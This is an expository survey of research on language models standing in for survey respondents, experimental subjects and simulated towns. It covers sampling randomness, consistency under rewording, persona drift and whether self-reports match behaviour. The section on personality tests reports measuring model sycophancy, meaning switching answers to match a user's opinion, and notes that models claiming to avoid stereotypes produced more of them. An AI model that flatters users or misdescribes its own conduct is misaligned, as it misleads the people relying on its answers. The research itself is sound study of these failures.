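# Behavioural inconsistency, cognitive biases and missing grounding in language model agents

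## Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on enormous collections of writing, and use them to run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop, usually with written instructions and a memory, and sometimes with tools such as a web browser. Companies use these agents to search, negotiate and analyse data. Social scientists also use language models as human surrogates, which means they describe a person to a model, give it a survey question or an experimental task, and treat the output as that person's answer.

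Researchers disagree about how far to rely on language models as surrogates for people or as agents. Their doubts are about whether the models behave consistently, which errors of judgement they make, and whether a system trained mostly on text can stand in for people with bodies and social lives. Much of the dispute stems from how a model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, units that can be as short as a single character or as long as a word. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability that this token comes next given all the earlier ones. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities,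 adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this random draw, called sampling, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 and "disagree" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, "disagree" comes up one time in five. At 2 it comes up one time in three, and at 0.5 about one time in seventeen. At zero the program always takes the most likely token, so "disagree" never appears. The researcher chooses the temperature, so a simulated person's consistency depends partly on that choice.

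A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call a model at that setting deterministic, which correctly describes the sampling rule. But rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model can still change the output, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating tests at temperature zero as well.

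The first phase of training teaches a language model to predict text and yields a base model, which will continue any document in any voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. They first show it examples of instructions with good responses. Human raters then score its outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and an algorithm adjusts the first model until its responses score well.

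Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, interpret this phase as refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can already produce, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that a model is not someone whose opinions a researcher can consult. When a model completes "Mao Zedong was", he argues, the answer reflects its training texts and tuning rather than an opinion of Mao. On either view, a researcher who wants a retired farmer's answers has to get them from a system that developers have tuned to be a helpful assistant.

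### From a model to an agent

Researchers usually make a language model stand in for a person by giving it a persona, a description of someone, and asking it to answer or act as them. A persona can contain very little detail. In the early experiments of *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a title and a surname were enough to define a new participant. More often the persona lists age, sex, race, education and political party, and some researchers write it as a short first-person autobiography.

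To simulate a respondent, a program gives the model a persona and a single question, and nothing carries over to the next question unless the program supplies it again. An agent also needs a record of earlier events. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, define an agent as a function that takes an incoming message and a current state and returns an action. At each step, the program assembles a prompt from the persona, the situation and selected records of earlier events. The model produces text, and the program turns that text into an action and records the outcome for the next round. The agent's memory is text stored outside the model, so records that the program doesn't retrieve have no influence on the agent's next action.

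### Respondents, subjects and a town

Argyle and her colleagues published the best-known early demonstration of language models standing in for survey respondents. They turned the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into first-person backstories covering traits such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". Averaged over the sample, the model's probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 for 2012, compared with 0.404 among the human respondents. The model and human figures were 0.432 and 0.477 for 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended.

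The model's predictions also matched individual people's votes 85 to 89 per cent of the time. Party affiliation accounts for much of this agreement, which reached 97 per cent among strong partisans, whose backstories nearly revealed their votes, and fell to 53 per cent among pure independents in 2020, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues claimed a correspondence with groups and expressly disclaimed the ability to simulate a specific individual.

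The second use is to replace the human subjects of an experiment with language models. In a 1986 study, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and about 82 per cent called this unfair or very unfair. In the 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same scenario at a temperature of 1. They used six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. GPT-4 rated larger increases as less fair. On the four-point scale, the socialist personas rated the increases about 1.4 points less fair than the moderate ones did, and the libertarian personas rated them about 0.9 points fairer.

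These results are plausible, but the 1986 study recorded little about its participants' politics, so there is no human figure to compare with the political gap. The answers were also very uniform, with all 100 identical in about half of the 24 combinations. A hundred draws from one persona resemble one person answering a hundred times, so they are a poor substitute for answers from a hundred different socialists. Horton and his co-authors also worried that GPT-4 had simply memorised the original study. They reran the experiment with other goods and events, with versions designed to change the result, and in ten other languages. The broad left-to-right ordering held in the new scenarios. Translation disrupted it more, moving the liberal personas from 0.73 points below the moderates to slightly above them.

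The third use is simulating a society. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants, all run on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each began as one paragraph of description. John Lin, for instance, is a pharmacist with a wife, a son and opinions about the neighbours. The program recorded whatever an agent observed or did as a dated sentence in a list called the memory stream. The full list was too long for a prompt, so before a decision the program scored each entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. The recency score fell with the hours since the entry was last used, and the model itself rated importance from 1 to 10 (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date). The program put the three scores on a common scale, added them and passed the highest-scoring entries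 to the model.

Two or three times in each simulated day, it also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries, and it stored these "reflections" with the other entries. Every day started with a plan. Without one, an agent would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one o'clock, because lunch is a sensible choice at each of those times.

Park and his fellow researchers gave one agent, the café owner Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, twelve other agents heard about the party through conversation, and five of them came. When the researchers questioned the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had not planned to attend. A hundred human judges found the agents' interview answers more believable than those of paid workers writing in the same roles. The evaluation tested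 only believability. The simulated town, Smallville, had no real counterpart to compare it with, and Park's team likened their agents to animated Disney characters. Later projects have kept the design and enlarged it. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, find memory, reflection and planning throughout the systems they review, one of which runs more than 10,000 agents.

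### The substitution thesis

Results like these can be taken to support what Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, call the substitution thesis, which holds that if agents can emulate people, they can replace real participants in research. Many people have seriously proposed this. Lin collects phrases such as "supplant human participants" from the academic literature and cites a company that advertises user research without the users. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) finds similar proposals in technical reports and start-up products, for tasks from psychology experiments to AI development.

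Simulations can be cheap and fast. The first of the GPT-3 studies by Argyle's group cost $29, and Horton's team ran its experiments in minutes. Simulations can also cover situations, such as a war, that no ethics board would let a researcher stage. Many of the researchers who work most closely with the method make weaker claims for it than the thesis. Horton and his co-authors compare a simulation to an economist's toy model, useful for finding ideas that a study of real people must then confirm. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend its use for now in pilot and exploratory work.

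Whether language models can emulate people depends on what "emulate" means. The evidence that they can usually consists of survey answers that resemble human ones. Mooney and colleagues object that human participants are useful because their behaviour is consistent across a study, so that what they report in a questionnaire predicts how they act in a later discussion. A model could match human questionnaire answers and then fail to act consistently with them. Lin adds that a correlation between human and model answers does not show that the same process produced them.

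Someone who only wants to forecast the total in next month's poll may reasonably ignore both objections, since a good record of forecasts would be enough. The objections matter more when a researcher wants to learn something new, such as how people would respond to a policy or message that nobody has yet tried on them. There are no human answers to compare the simulation with, so confidence in it has to come from confidence in how it works.

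That confidence depends on three questions, the first of which is whether the behaviour is consistent. One Smallville agent, Tom, said that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but in the same answer said that he was unsure whether there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed another.

The second question is whether the behaviour shows cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. Horton's team tested for status quo bias by asking models to divide a safety budget between roads and cars. Some models strongly favoured whichever split the prompt presented as the status quo, while others hardly did. People show this bias too, so a model standing in for people should show it to about the same degree, but an agent that draws up real budgets would be better without it.

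The third question is whether the behaviour is grounded, meaning that the words connect to what they are about through perception, action or shared social life. Some agents in Smallville walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory. It had room for only one person, while most dormitory bathrooms have room for several. Park's team suggested relabelling it a "one-person bathroom". If that fixes the problem, the agents needed a better description rather than a body. A good part of the debate about grounding is over which of the two agents lack in harder cases.

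### How consistent should a stand-in be?

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so a surrogate need not either. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used a survey that put the same political questions to Americans twice, ten days apart. Respondents mostly repeated their answers. The researchers found that two answers drawn from one persona generally agree less often than two answers from one person. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), however, simulated respondents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were more consistent than people, with a retest reliability of 0.93 against a pooled human figure of 0.78, although that estimate rests on only 28 respondents.

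Bang and colleagues therefore divide a model's reliability by the human value and, when choosing between methods, count a departure from 1 in either direction as an error. Ratios below 1 matter because noise can be mistaken for human variety. Researchers who find their surrogates too uniform often raise the temperature or add an instruction to be diverse. On Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, these changes left the personas with 33 to 59 per cent of human reliability, and their opinions changed roughly twice as much over the ten days as people's did. Much of the new variety thus came from individual personas contradicting themselves.

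A persona could score perfectly on this measure without reproducing the reasons people change their answers. Over ten days, some people misread a question or lose interest, and others really do change their minds. Nothing happens to a persona between its two answers, which are separate draws from the same probabilities, so a researcher could match the human rate of switching by choosing the right sampling temperature. A study of how opinions change would need to reproduce the reasons too, but a study of opinions on a given day might not.

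Human inconsistency also doesn't excuse inconsistency in an agent used for work. If an agent analyses the same sales data twice and reaches opposite conclusions, it doesn't help the company to know that two tired analysts might have disagreed too.

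## Consistency when a question is repeated, reworded or asked later

Repeat variance is how much an agent's answers differ when a program runs the identical prompt again. An agent with high repeat variance may draw opposite conclusions from the same sales data on different runs. Rewording sensitivity is how much answers change when the wording or layout changes but the question does not, such as when a colleague phrases the request another way or puts the columns in a different order. Persona drift is a gradual change in an agent's assigned character over a conversation or simulation. For example, a simulated neighbour may start the week quarrelsome and end it polite to everyone, with nothing in the story to explain the change.

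Psychologists have long checked their questionnaires for similar faults, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies their standards to language models. Test-retest reliability measures how stable scores are when the same respondent takes the same test again, while parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between versions of a test that mean the same thing. It is hard to study either one in isolation with people, because they remember the first test and have new experiences before the second. A researcher can give a language model the same prompt a thousand times without it retaining anything from earlier attempts.

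For numerical answers, repeat variance and rewording sensitivity separate exactly. Suppose a researcher writes one question in several wordings and runs each wording equally often. The variance of all the answers is then

Var(answer) = average variance within each wording + variance of the wordings' averages

The first term is repeat variance and the second is rewording sensitivity. Either can be close to zero while the other is large. One answer to each of two wordings cannot establish an effect of wording, because repeat variance alone could make the two answers differ.

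In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of inconsistency with a single 120-item personality questionnaire, which they gave to seven models since replaced by newer ones. They put each item to the model in a fresh session and ran the questionnaire three times. GPT-3.5-Turbo looked fairly reliable when the questionnaire was simply repeated. At temperature zero, it gave the same score all three times on 87 per cent of the items. The figure fell to 41 per cent when the three runs used different temperatures, and to 12 per cent when they used different synonyms for the answer options, such as "Completely Aligned" for "Strongly agree". Changing the order of the options had the same effect as changing the synonyms.

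Small changes in formatting can reverse a finding. In an experiment that Lin reviews, many of GPT models' moral preferences reversed when researchers relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lin also cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points from changes such as adding spaces or reordering examples, though that is the worst case in the studies he reviews.

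### The 11-20 money request game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the 11-20 money request game in 2012 to measure how many steps ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. If one player requests 20 and the other 19, the first receives 20 shekels and the second receives 39.

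Level-k reasoning is the usual way to interpret the answers. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent and asks for 20, the largest sure amount. A level-1 player expects the opponent to ask for 20 and asks for 19. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. A request of 20 − k therefore suggests k steps of reasoning. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reproduces the choices of the 108 students who played the original game. The last column of the table shows what each request would earn on average against those students, which is the request plus 20 times the share who asked for one shekel more.

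| Request | Level | Students (%) | Equilibrium (%) | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30 | 15 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32 | 20 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 25 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13 | 0 | 14.2 or less |

The most common request was 17. According to the level-k account, people who request 17 expect their opponent to think two steps ahead and request 18, so they go one step further. So many students did request 18 that 17 earned more than any other request. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that the students were a mixture of level-0, level-1, level-2 and level-3 players, plus some who chose at random.

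The equilibrium column shows the proportions in which two perfectly rational players would pick their requests at random. When both do so, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average, so neither player can gain by changing. Half of their requests would be 15 or 16, which only 7 per cent of the students chose.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the game between February and April 2024 in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, published in PNAS in 2025. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and four Llama models from Meta. Each played 1,000 separate sessions at a temperature of 0.5. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20, and GPT-4 requested 19 in every session. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range, with a standard deviation of 2.57, compared with about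 2.0 for the students. No model matched the students' distribution of requests.

The researchers then translated the rules or added a line telling the model it was a "rational" or "human" player. The table shows the average request, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.00 (0.00) | 15.51 (2.57) |
| Chinese | 19.99 (0.08) | 17.51 (1.70) |
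| Spanish | 19.15 (0.36) | 15.11 (0.67) |
| German | 19.01 (0.12) | 18.09 (1.68) |
| English, rational player | 19.00 (0.00) | 15.26 (0.73) |
| English, human player | 19.00 (0.00) | 15.27 (0.98) |

GPT-4 had no repeat variance in English and almost none in Chinese, but it gave a different answer in each language. By the formula above, the language of the prompt accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in an equal mix of its English and Chinese answers. For GPT-3.5, language accounts for about 17 per cent, and the rest is repeat variance. Repeating only the English prompt would not have shown GPT-4's sensitivity to language, however many times it was run.

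The change in GPT-4's answer made little difference to its payoff, since 19 earns 20.2 shekels against the students and 20 earns 20. But a researcher using the game to classify reasoners would have recorded GPT-4 as a level-1 player in English and a level-0 player in Chinese. Gao and colleagues had no Chinese players to compare with, so their data cannot show whether Chinese speakers also play differently. If they do, a good surrogate should arguably reflect that, although nothing in the prompt asked for a Chinese player.

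The results for assigned roles are harder to defend. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer as a human player, as a researcher might do to get more human answers, cut the standard deviation of its answers from 2.57 to 0.98, about half that of the students. Telling it to be rational had nearly the same effect. Adding the age, gender, income and other details of 143 real American participants did not make the models' answers more varied or more human either.

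A surrogate should also change its answer when people would. In a version known as the cycle game, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but asking for 20 looks more attractive. Among the 72 students who played this version, 47 per cent chose 19, compared with 12 per cent in the original. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time in both versions, so it was consistent but failed to respond to a change that affected people's choices.

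Gao's team repeated its tests in October 2024. GPT-4's request was still 19 shekels every time, but Claude 3 Sonnet's average request fell from 19.99 to 19.03, so nearly all its answers had dropped by one shekel. The team recommends repeating experiments over time to catch unannounced updates, after which a published result may describe a system that nobody can run any more.

Gao and colleagues' suggestion that requests of 19 and 20 show shallow reasoning is less certain, because some of the models' explanations for their choices got the rules wrong. The Claude 3 models sometimes stated that asking for one shekel more than the opponent would earn the bonus, and GPT-3.5 described 12, 15 or 16 as the request with the highest payoff. A model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at a number, but these errors make it risky to convert the number into a count of reasoning steps.

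### Newer models and the source of human variety

All eight models are more than two and a half years old. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test on recent models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on a modified game with requests from 50 to 70. Asking for exactly two less than the opponent earned a bonus of 24, and asking for one less earned 8, so a model could not succeed by reciting the published solution. The prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9, and the correct answer was to reason one level deeper.

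Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma gave exactly the right request in 88 to 91 per cent of trials. Sonnet did so in 49 per cent, but 99 per cent of its requests were within one level of the right one. Against deeper opponents, it regularly computed each step correctly but stopped one step short. Because this mistake is consistent, repeating the prompt would not expose it.

Models from 2026 can therefore follow this kind of reasoning for ten steps. Zhang and Sarkar always gave the models information about the opponent, whereas Gao's team gave none, so the newer experiment does not show which number the newer models would choose by default or whether they would choose it every time. If their choices still cluster on 19, it is probably not because they are unable to reason further.

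The same skill also varied between games. In another condition, the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves. With the least noisy histories, all four were right in at least 80 per cent of trials of the modified 11-20 game. In a bargaining game, where two players each demand a share of a fixed sum, none was right in more than 2.5 per cent of trials, so testing a model only on the first game would not have revealed its failure on the second.

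The students' requests differed partly because they reasoned to different depths, so even a model that reasons well can be a poor stand-in for a group of people. Manning and Horton ran the original game 1,000 times on GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, and it requested 19 in 87 per cent of the runs. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, but variation around one number differs from variation caused by different depths of reasoning.

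*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examined this on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, using six model sizes and 360 combinations of settings. Temperature widened the spread of choices, but Teo concludes that such settings recover some of the human spread without the strategic process that produces it in people. Manning and Horton got much closer to the students' distribution by giving different agents different instructions. They prompted nearly half of their GPT-4o agents to vary between level-1, level-2 and level-3 thinking, and about a third to vary between level 0 and level 5. They had chosen these proportions to fit the students' data, so a close match on that game was to be expected.

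### Agents that vary less than people

Other experiments, using more complicated tasks, find less extreme versions of what GPT-4 did when it was given the same request a thousand times. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compares human sellers in an auction with agents run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model ran 40 agents, which were given the demographic details of real people. Each agent sold an item in 60 rounds, and before each round it set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which it would not sell. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was greater.

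The reserve prices that people set had a standard deviation of 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the three models. GPT-4o's agents also used very few different prices. Feng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which rises as choices spread more evenly over more options. GPT-4o's entropy was 1.43 bits, less than that of a random choice among three equally likely prices. People's entropy was 5.08 bits, equivalent to a random choice among about 34 equally likely prices.

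When the researchers ran the whole experiment three times, the sequences of prices and profits correlated above 0.99, and varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference. Average profits were nearly equal, at 33 to 35 per round for the models and 33 for people, because a low reserve price seldom affects what the winning bidder pays. Comparing only the profits would therefore have made the simulation look successful.

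Feng's team found similarly stable strategies for the same models in the newsvendor problem, in which a vendor orders newspapers over 30 rounds without knowing the day's demand. The strategies fluctuated little from round to round and differed little between agents.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) studies people and a newer model, GPT-5, in the inspection game, where one player decides whether to work and the other decides whether to check. People and GPT-5 agents earned similar amounts, but people differed most from one another in how often they switched between their options.

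Answers can also vary little across repeats and still be far from the true value. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play patients from five published case reports. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each case report gave the real patient's score on the EDE-Q, a standard eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, and the researchers left that score out of the prompt. The model wrote a first-person account of eating-related situations and then filled in the questionnaire as the patient. The researchers aimed for 50 runs of every combination of model, patient and level of detail in the description.

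They summarised the variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, a standard deviation of 0.15 around an average score of 5 gives 3 per cent. Five of the six models had coefficients of 2 to 4 per cent, and GPT OSS had 7.7 per cent. In 30 per cent of the combinations of questionnaire item and condition, every run gave the same score.

All six models nevertheless portrayed the patients as too ill, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. They were about right on the most severe case, which had a real score of 5.25, but their portrayals of the mildest case scored between 4.1 and 5.4, against a real score of 2.64. A trainee therapist who practised on these patients would hardly ever meet a moderate case.

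The scores were stable partly for the same reason they were wrong. The models tended to put items about body dissatisfaction and weight at the top of the scale whichever patient they were playing, and a score that is always at the top cannot vary. The proportion of items with no variation was highest for concern about weight, at 42 per cent, and lowest for concern about eating, at 18 per cent. The choice of model accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in overall scores, and the choice of patient for only 14 per cent. Reducing a full case history to a diagnosis, a few physical details and the frequency of symptoms made almost no difference. The models seem to have very reliably reproduced a stereotype of the illness.

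Agents sometimes vary more than people. GPT-3.5 did so in the 11-20 game, and simulated survey respondents, when retested, have been more consistent than people in some cases and less consistent in others, depending on the model and its settings. The recurring problem is that a single stability score does not show whether the answers are right or whether they would stay the same if the question were reworded.

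### How a character changes during a conversation

Repeating a prompt in fresh sessions cannot reveal persona drift, because each session starts from the beginning. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) therefore ran one experiment on separate conversations and another on long ones. They tested GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B in December 2025. The personas had strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which the researchers scored from 0 to 36 in two ways. The tested model filled in a questionnaire about itself in character, and three language models rated the persona from its text without seeing the persona's description.

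The questionnaire scores were stable across separate conversations. About 7 per cent of the total variation remained after accounting for persona, model and prompt. Differences between three versions of the persona prompt, which the researchers intended to be equivalent, accounted for less than 1 per cent.

That last figure understates how sensitive the models were to wording. The strong personas averaged 29 points and the weak ones 1.2, a gap so large that almost any other effect would account for a small share of the variance. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 points when the prompt described how often its symptoms occurred in words, but 15.1 when the prompt gave ratings on a seven-point scale. For anyone simulating a moderate case, a six-point difference on a 36-point scale is considerable. With the strong persona, the ratings produced slightly higher scores than the words did, so the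 effects for the two personas partly cancelled when the researchers pooled them.

In the second experiment, each persona talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions, and the researchers took measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18. The agents kept reporting severe symptoms in the questionnaire but showed fewer of them in conversation. Between the first and last measurements, their self-reports changed by 0.2 points or less on average, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong personas and by 2.4 for the moderate ones. Ratings of the strong persona fell most on GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least on Claude, by 1.6.

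The size of this effect is uncertain because the observers were language models. Five psychologists rated 20 of the written accounts from the first kind of task, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the models, but this check did not cover the later stages of a long conversation. The model raters also agreed less with one another as the conversation went on, with agreement falling from 0.83 after turn 6 to 0.69 after turn 18, on a measure where 1 is perfect. No one with ADHD went through the same 18 turns for comparison, and a run of bland questions might give such a person fewer chances to show symptoms too. However, the raters saw the whole conversation so far, including its more vivid beginning, so the last few turns alone might have scored even lower.

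A persona can also become more extreme during a conversation. Haase's team held nine-exchange conversations with its simulated patients, using all its models except Llama. The patients' own scores rose in four of the five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on the six-point scale, and fell slightly in GPT OSS. The increases were small, but they made patients who had started out too ill slightly worse. They came mostly from questions about restricting food, where scores rose by 0.21 to 0.74 points. Scores on the items about shape and weight, many already at the top of the scale, hardly changed.

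One likely cause of drift is the growing length of the conversation. A persona description is usually a short text at the start of the prompt. It may be most of what the model has to go on at the first question, but by the eighteenth turn it is a small part, and much of the rest is the agent's own replies. If an early reply is milder than the description, it becomes an example for the next one.

When Gao and colleagues added three sample answers to the 11-20 game, the models' requests clustered around those samples. Sandhan and colleagues found that keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement across reworded options from 12 to 70 per cent. It also moved the model's measured personality far from the one they had found with isolated questions, so an agent's history can make its answers more consistent while also changing them.

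This could explain why the self-reports in *Stable Personas* held steady. A questionnaire item about forgetfulness points the model back to the description of a forgetful person, while a neutral question about the day does not. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that limits on the models' working memory may be involved. The conversations still fit in the prompt, at least on GPT 5.1, which showed the largest fall and accepts far more text than 18 turns. A model can give the description too little weight even when it is still in the prompt.

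Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Longer simulations exceed this limit, so the program has to drop or summarise whatever does not fit. If it drops the oldest text first, the persona description disappears unless the program adds it again at every step. A summary may record that two neighbours argued but omit the sarcasm that made one of them recognisable.

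Agents in Smallville retrieve only some of their memories at a time, and this selection can weaken or exaggerate a character's traits. The program ranks recent memories higher, so if a hot-tempered agent has had a quiet week, most of the memories it retrieves will describe calm behaviour. The model will then probably produce more calm behaviour, which the program will store as a new memory. But the program also ranks important memories higher, and a shouting match counts as more important than a peaceful breakfast. An agent that keeps retrieving its quarrels may become angrier than it was written to be. Which effect is stronger could depend on how the designer weights recency against importance.

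Some change over time is realistic, since people also adjust to what happens to them. In Teo's second game, four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own. People typically give about half their tokens at first, then give less as they gain experience of the game. The Qwen 2.5 agents' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

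## Whether agents act as they describe themselves

The ADHD personas whose self-reports held steady while their symptoms faded in conversation seem to have lacked behavioural coherence, which is agreement between what an agent reports about itself and what it does later. Mooney and colleagues point out that this lack is hard to spot when each stage of a study looks human. For example, two agents might express opposite views in a private survey and both report that they rarely change their minds, then agree about everything in a friendly conversation. People give such survey answers and have such conversations, so only a comparison of the two stages reveals a problem. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly argues that developers mostly judge role-play by whether the agent stays in character and gives sensible reasons, whereas a simulation needs decisions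 that follow from stable preferences and incentives.

People's self-reports are imperfect guides too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects the correlations for people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while the intention to do a particular thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. An agent used as a surrogate for people should come near these figures, but the behaviour of an agent that handles a company's refunds should match its self-description more closely.

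### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to twelve post-trained models. Six were small Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One questionnaire measured the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another measured self-control. Each model answered 27 times, under different system prompts, temperatures and random draws.

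In separate sessions, the models did tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, repeated it with a user's opinion that opposed the model's answer, and recorded whether the model switched sides. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

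Human studies give an expected direction for most pairs of trait and task. For instance, more extraverted people take more risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A weak link between traits and behaviour, like the one in people, could explain why so few associations were significant, but not why only 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, since with such a link the significant associations should mostly have done so.

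The team also gave the models an agreeable persona and tested which scores distinguished agents with the persona from those without it. When an agent's self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had the persona were more than 30 times as high. For sycophancy, the odds changed by a factor of between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on how the researchers worded the persona, where a factor of 1 means the score gives no information. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

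Qwen3-235B was an exception. Of its associations between traits and tasks, significant or not, 82 per cent ran in the human direction, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance, so these figures are weak evidence that scale helps. Even if none of the twelve models had any real link between traits and behaviour, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would appear to.

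The design also made a link between trait scores and behaviour hard to find. A model without a persona is in effect one respondent, whose trait scores differ between runs only because of sampling and small changes to the prompt. The researchers tested whether a run that happened to score higher on extraversion matched a run that took more risks in an unrelated session. The persona experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the trait on purpose.

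Kocielnik and Han's follow-up addressed both problems. It tested eleven models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open models, including Qwen3-235B. The researchers measured broad traits and also asked about attitudes and intentions towards the task, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. They put the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table shows the average correlations between these task-specific self-reports and behaviour.

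| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Across the first three tasks, the average in a shared conversation was 0.40, within the human range. Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. On the last task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

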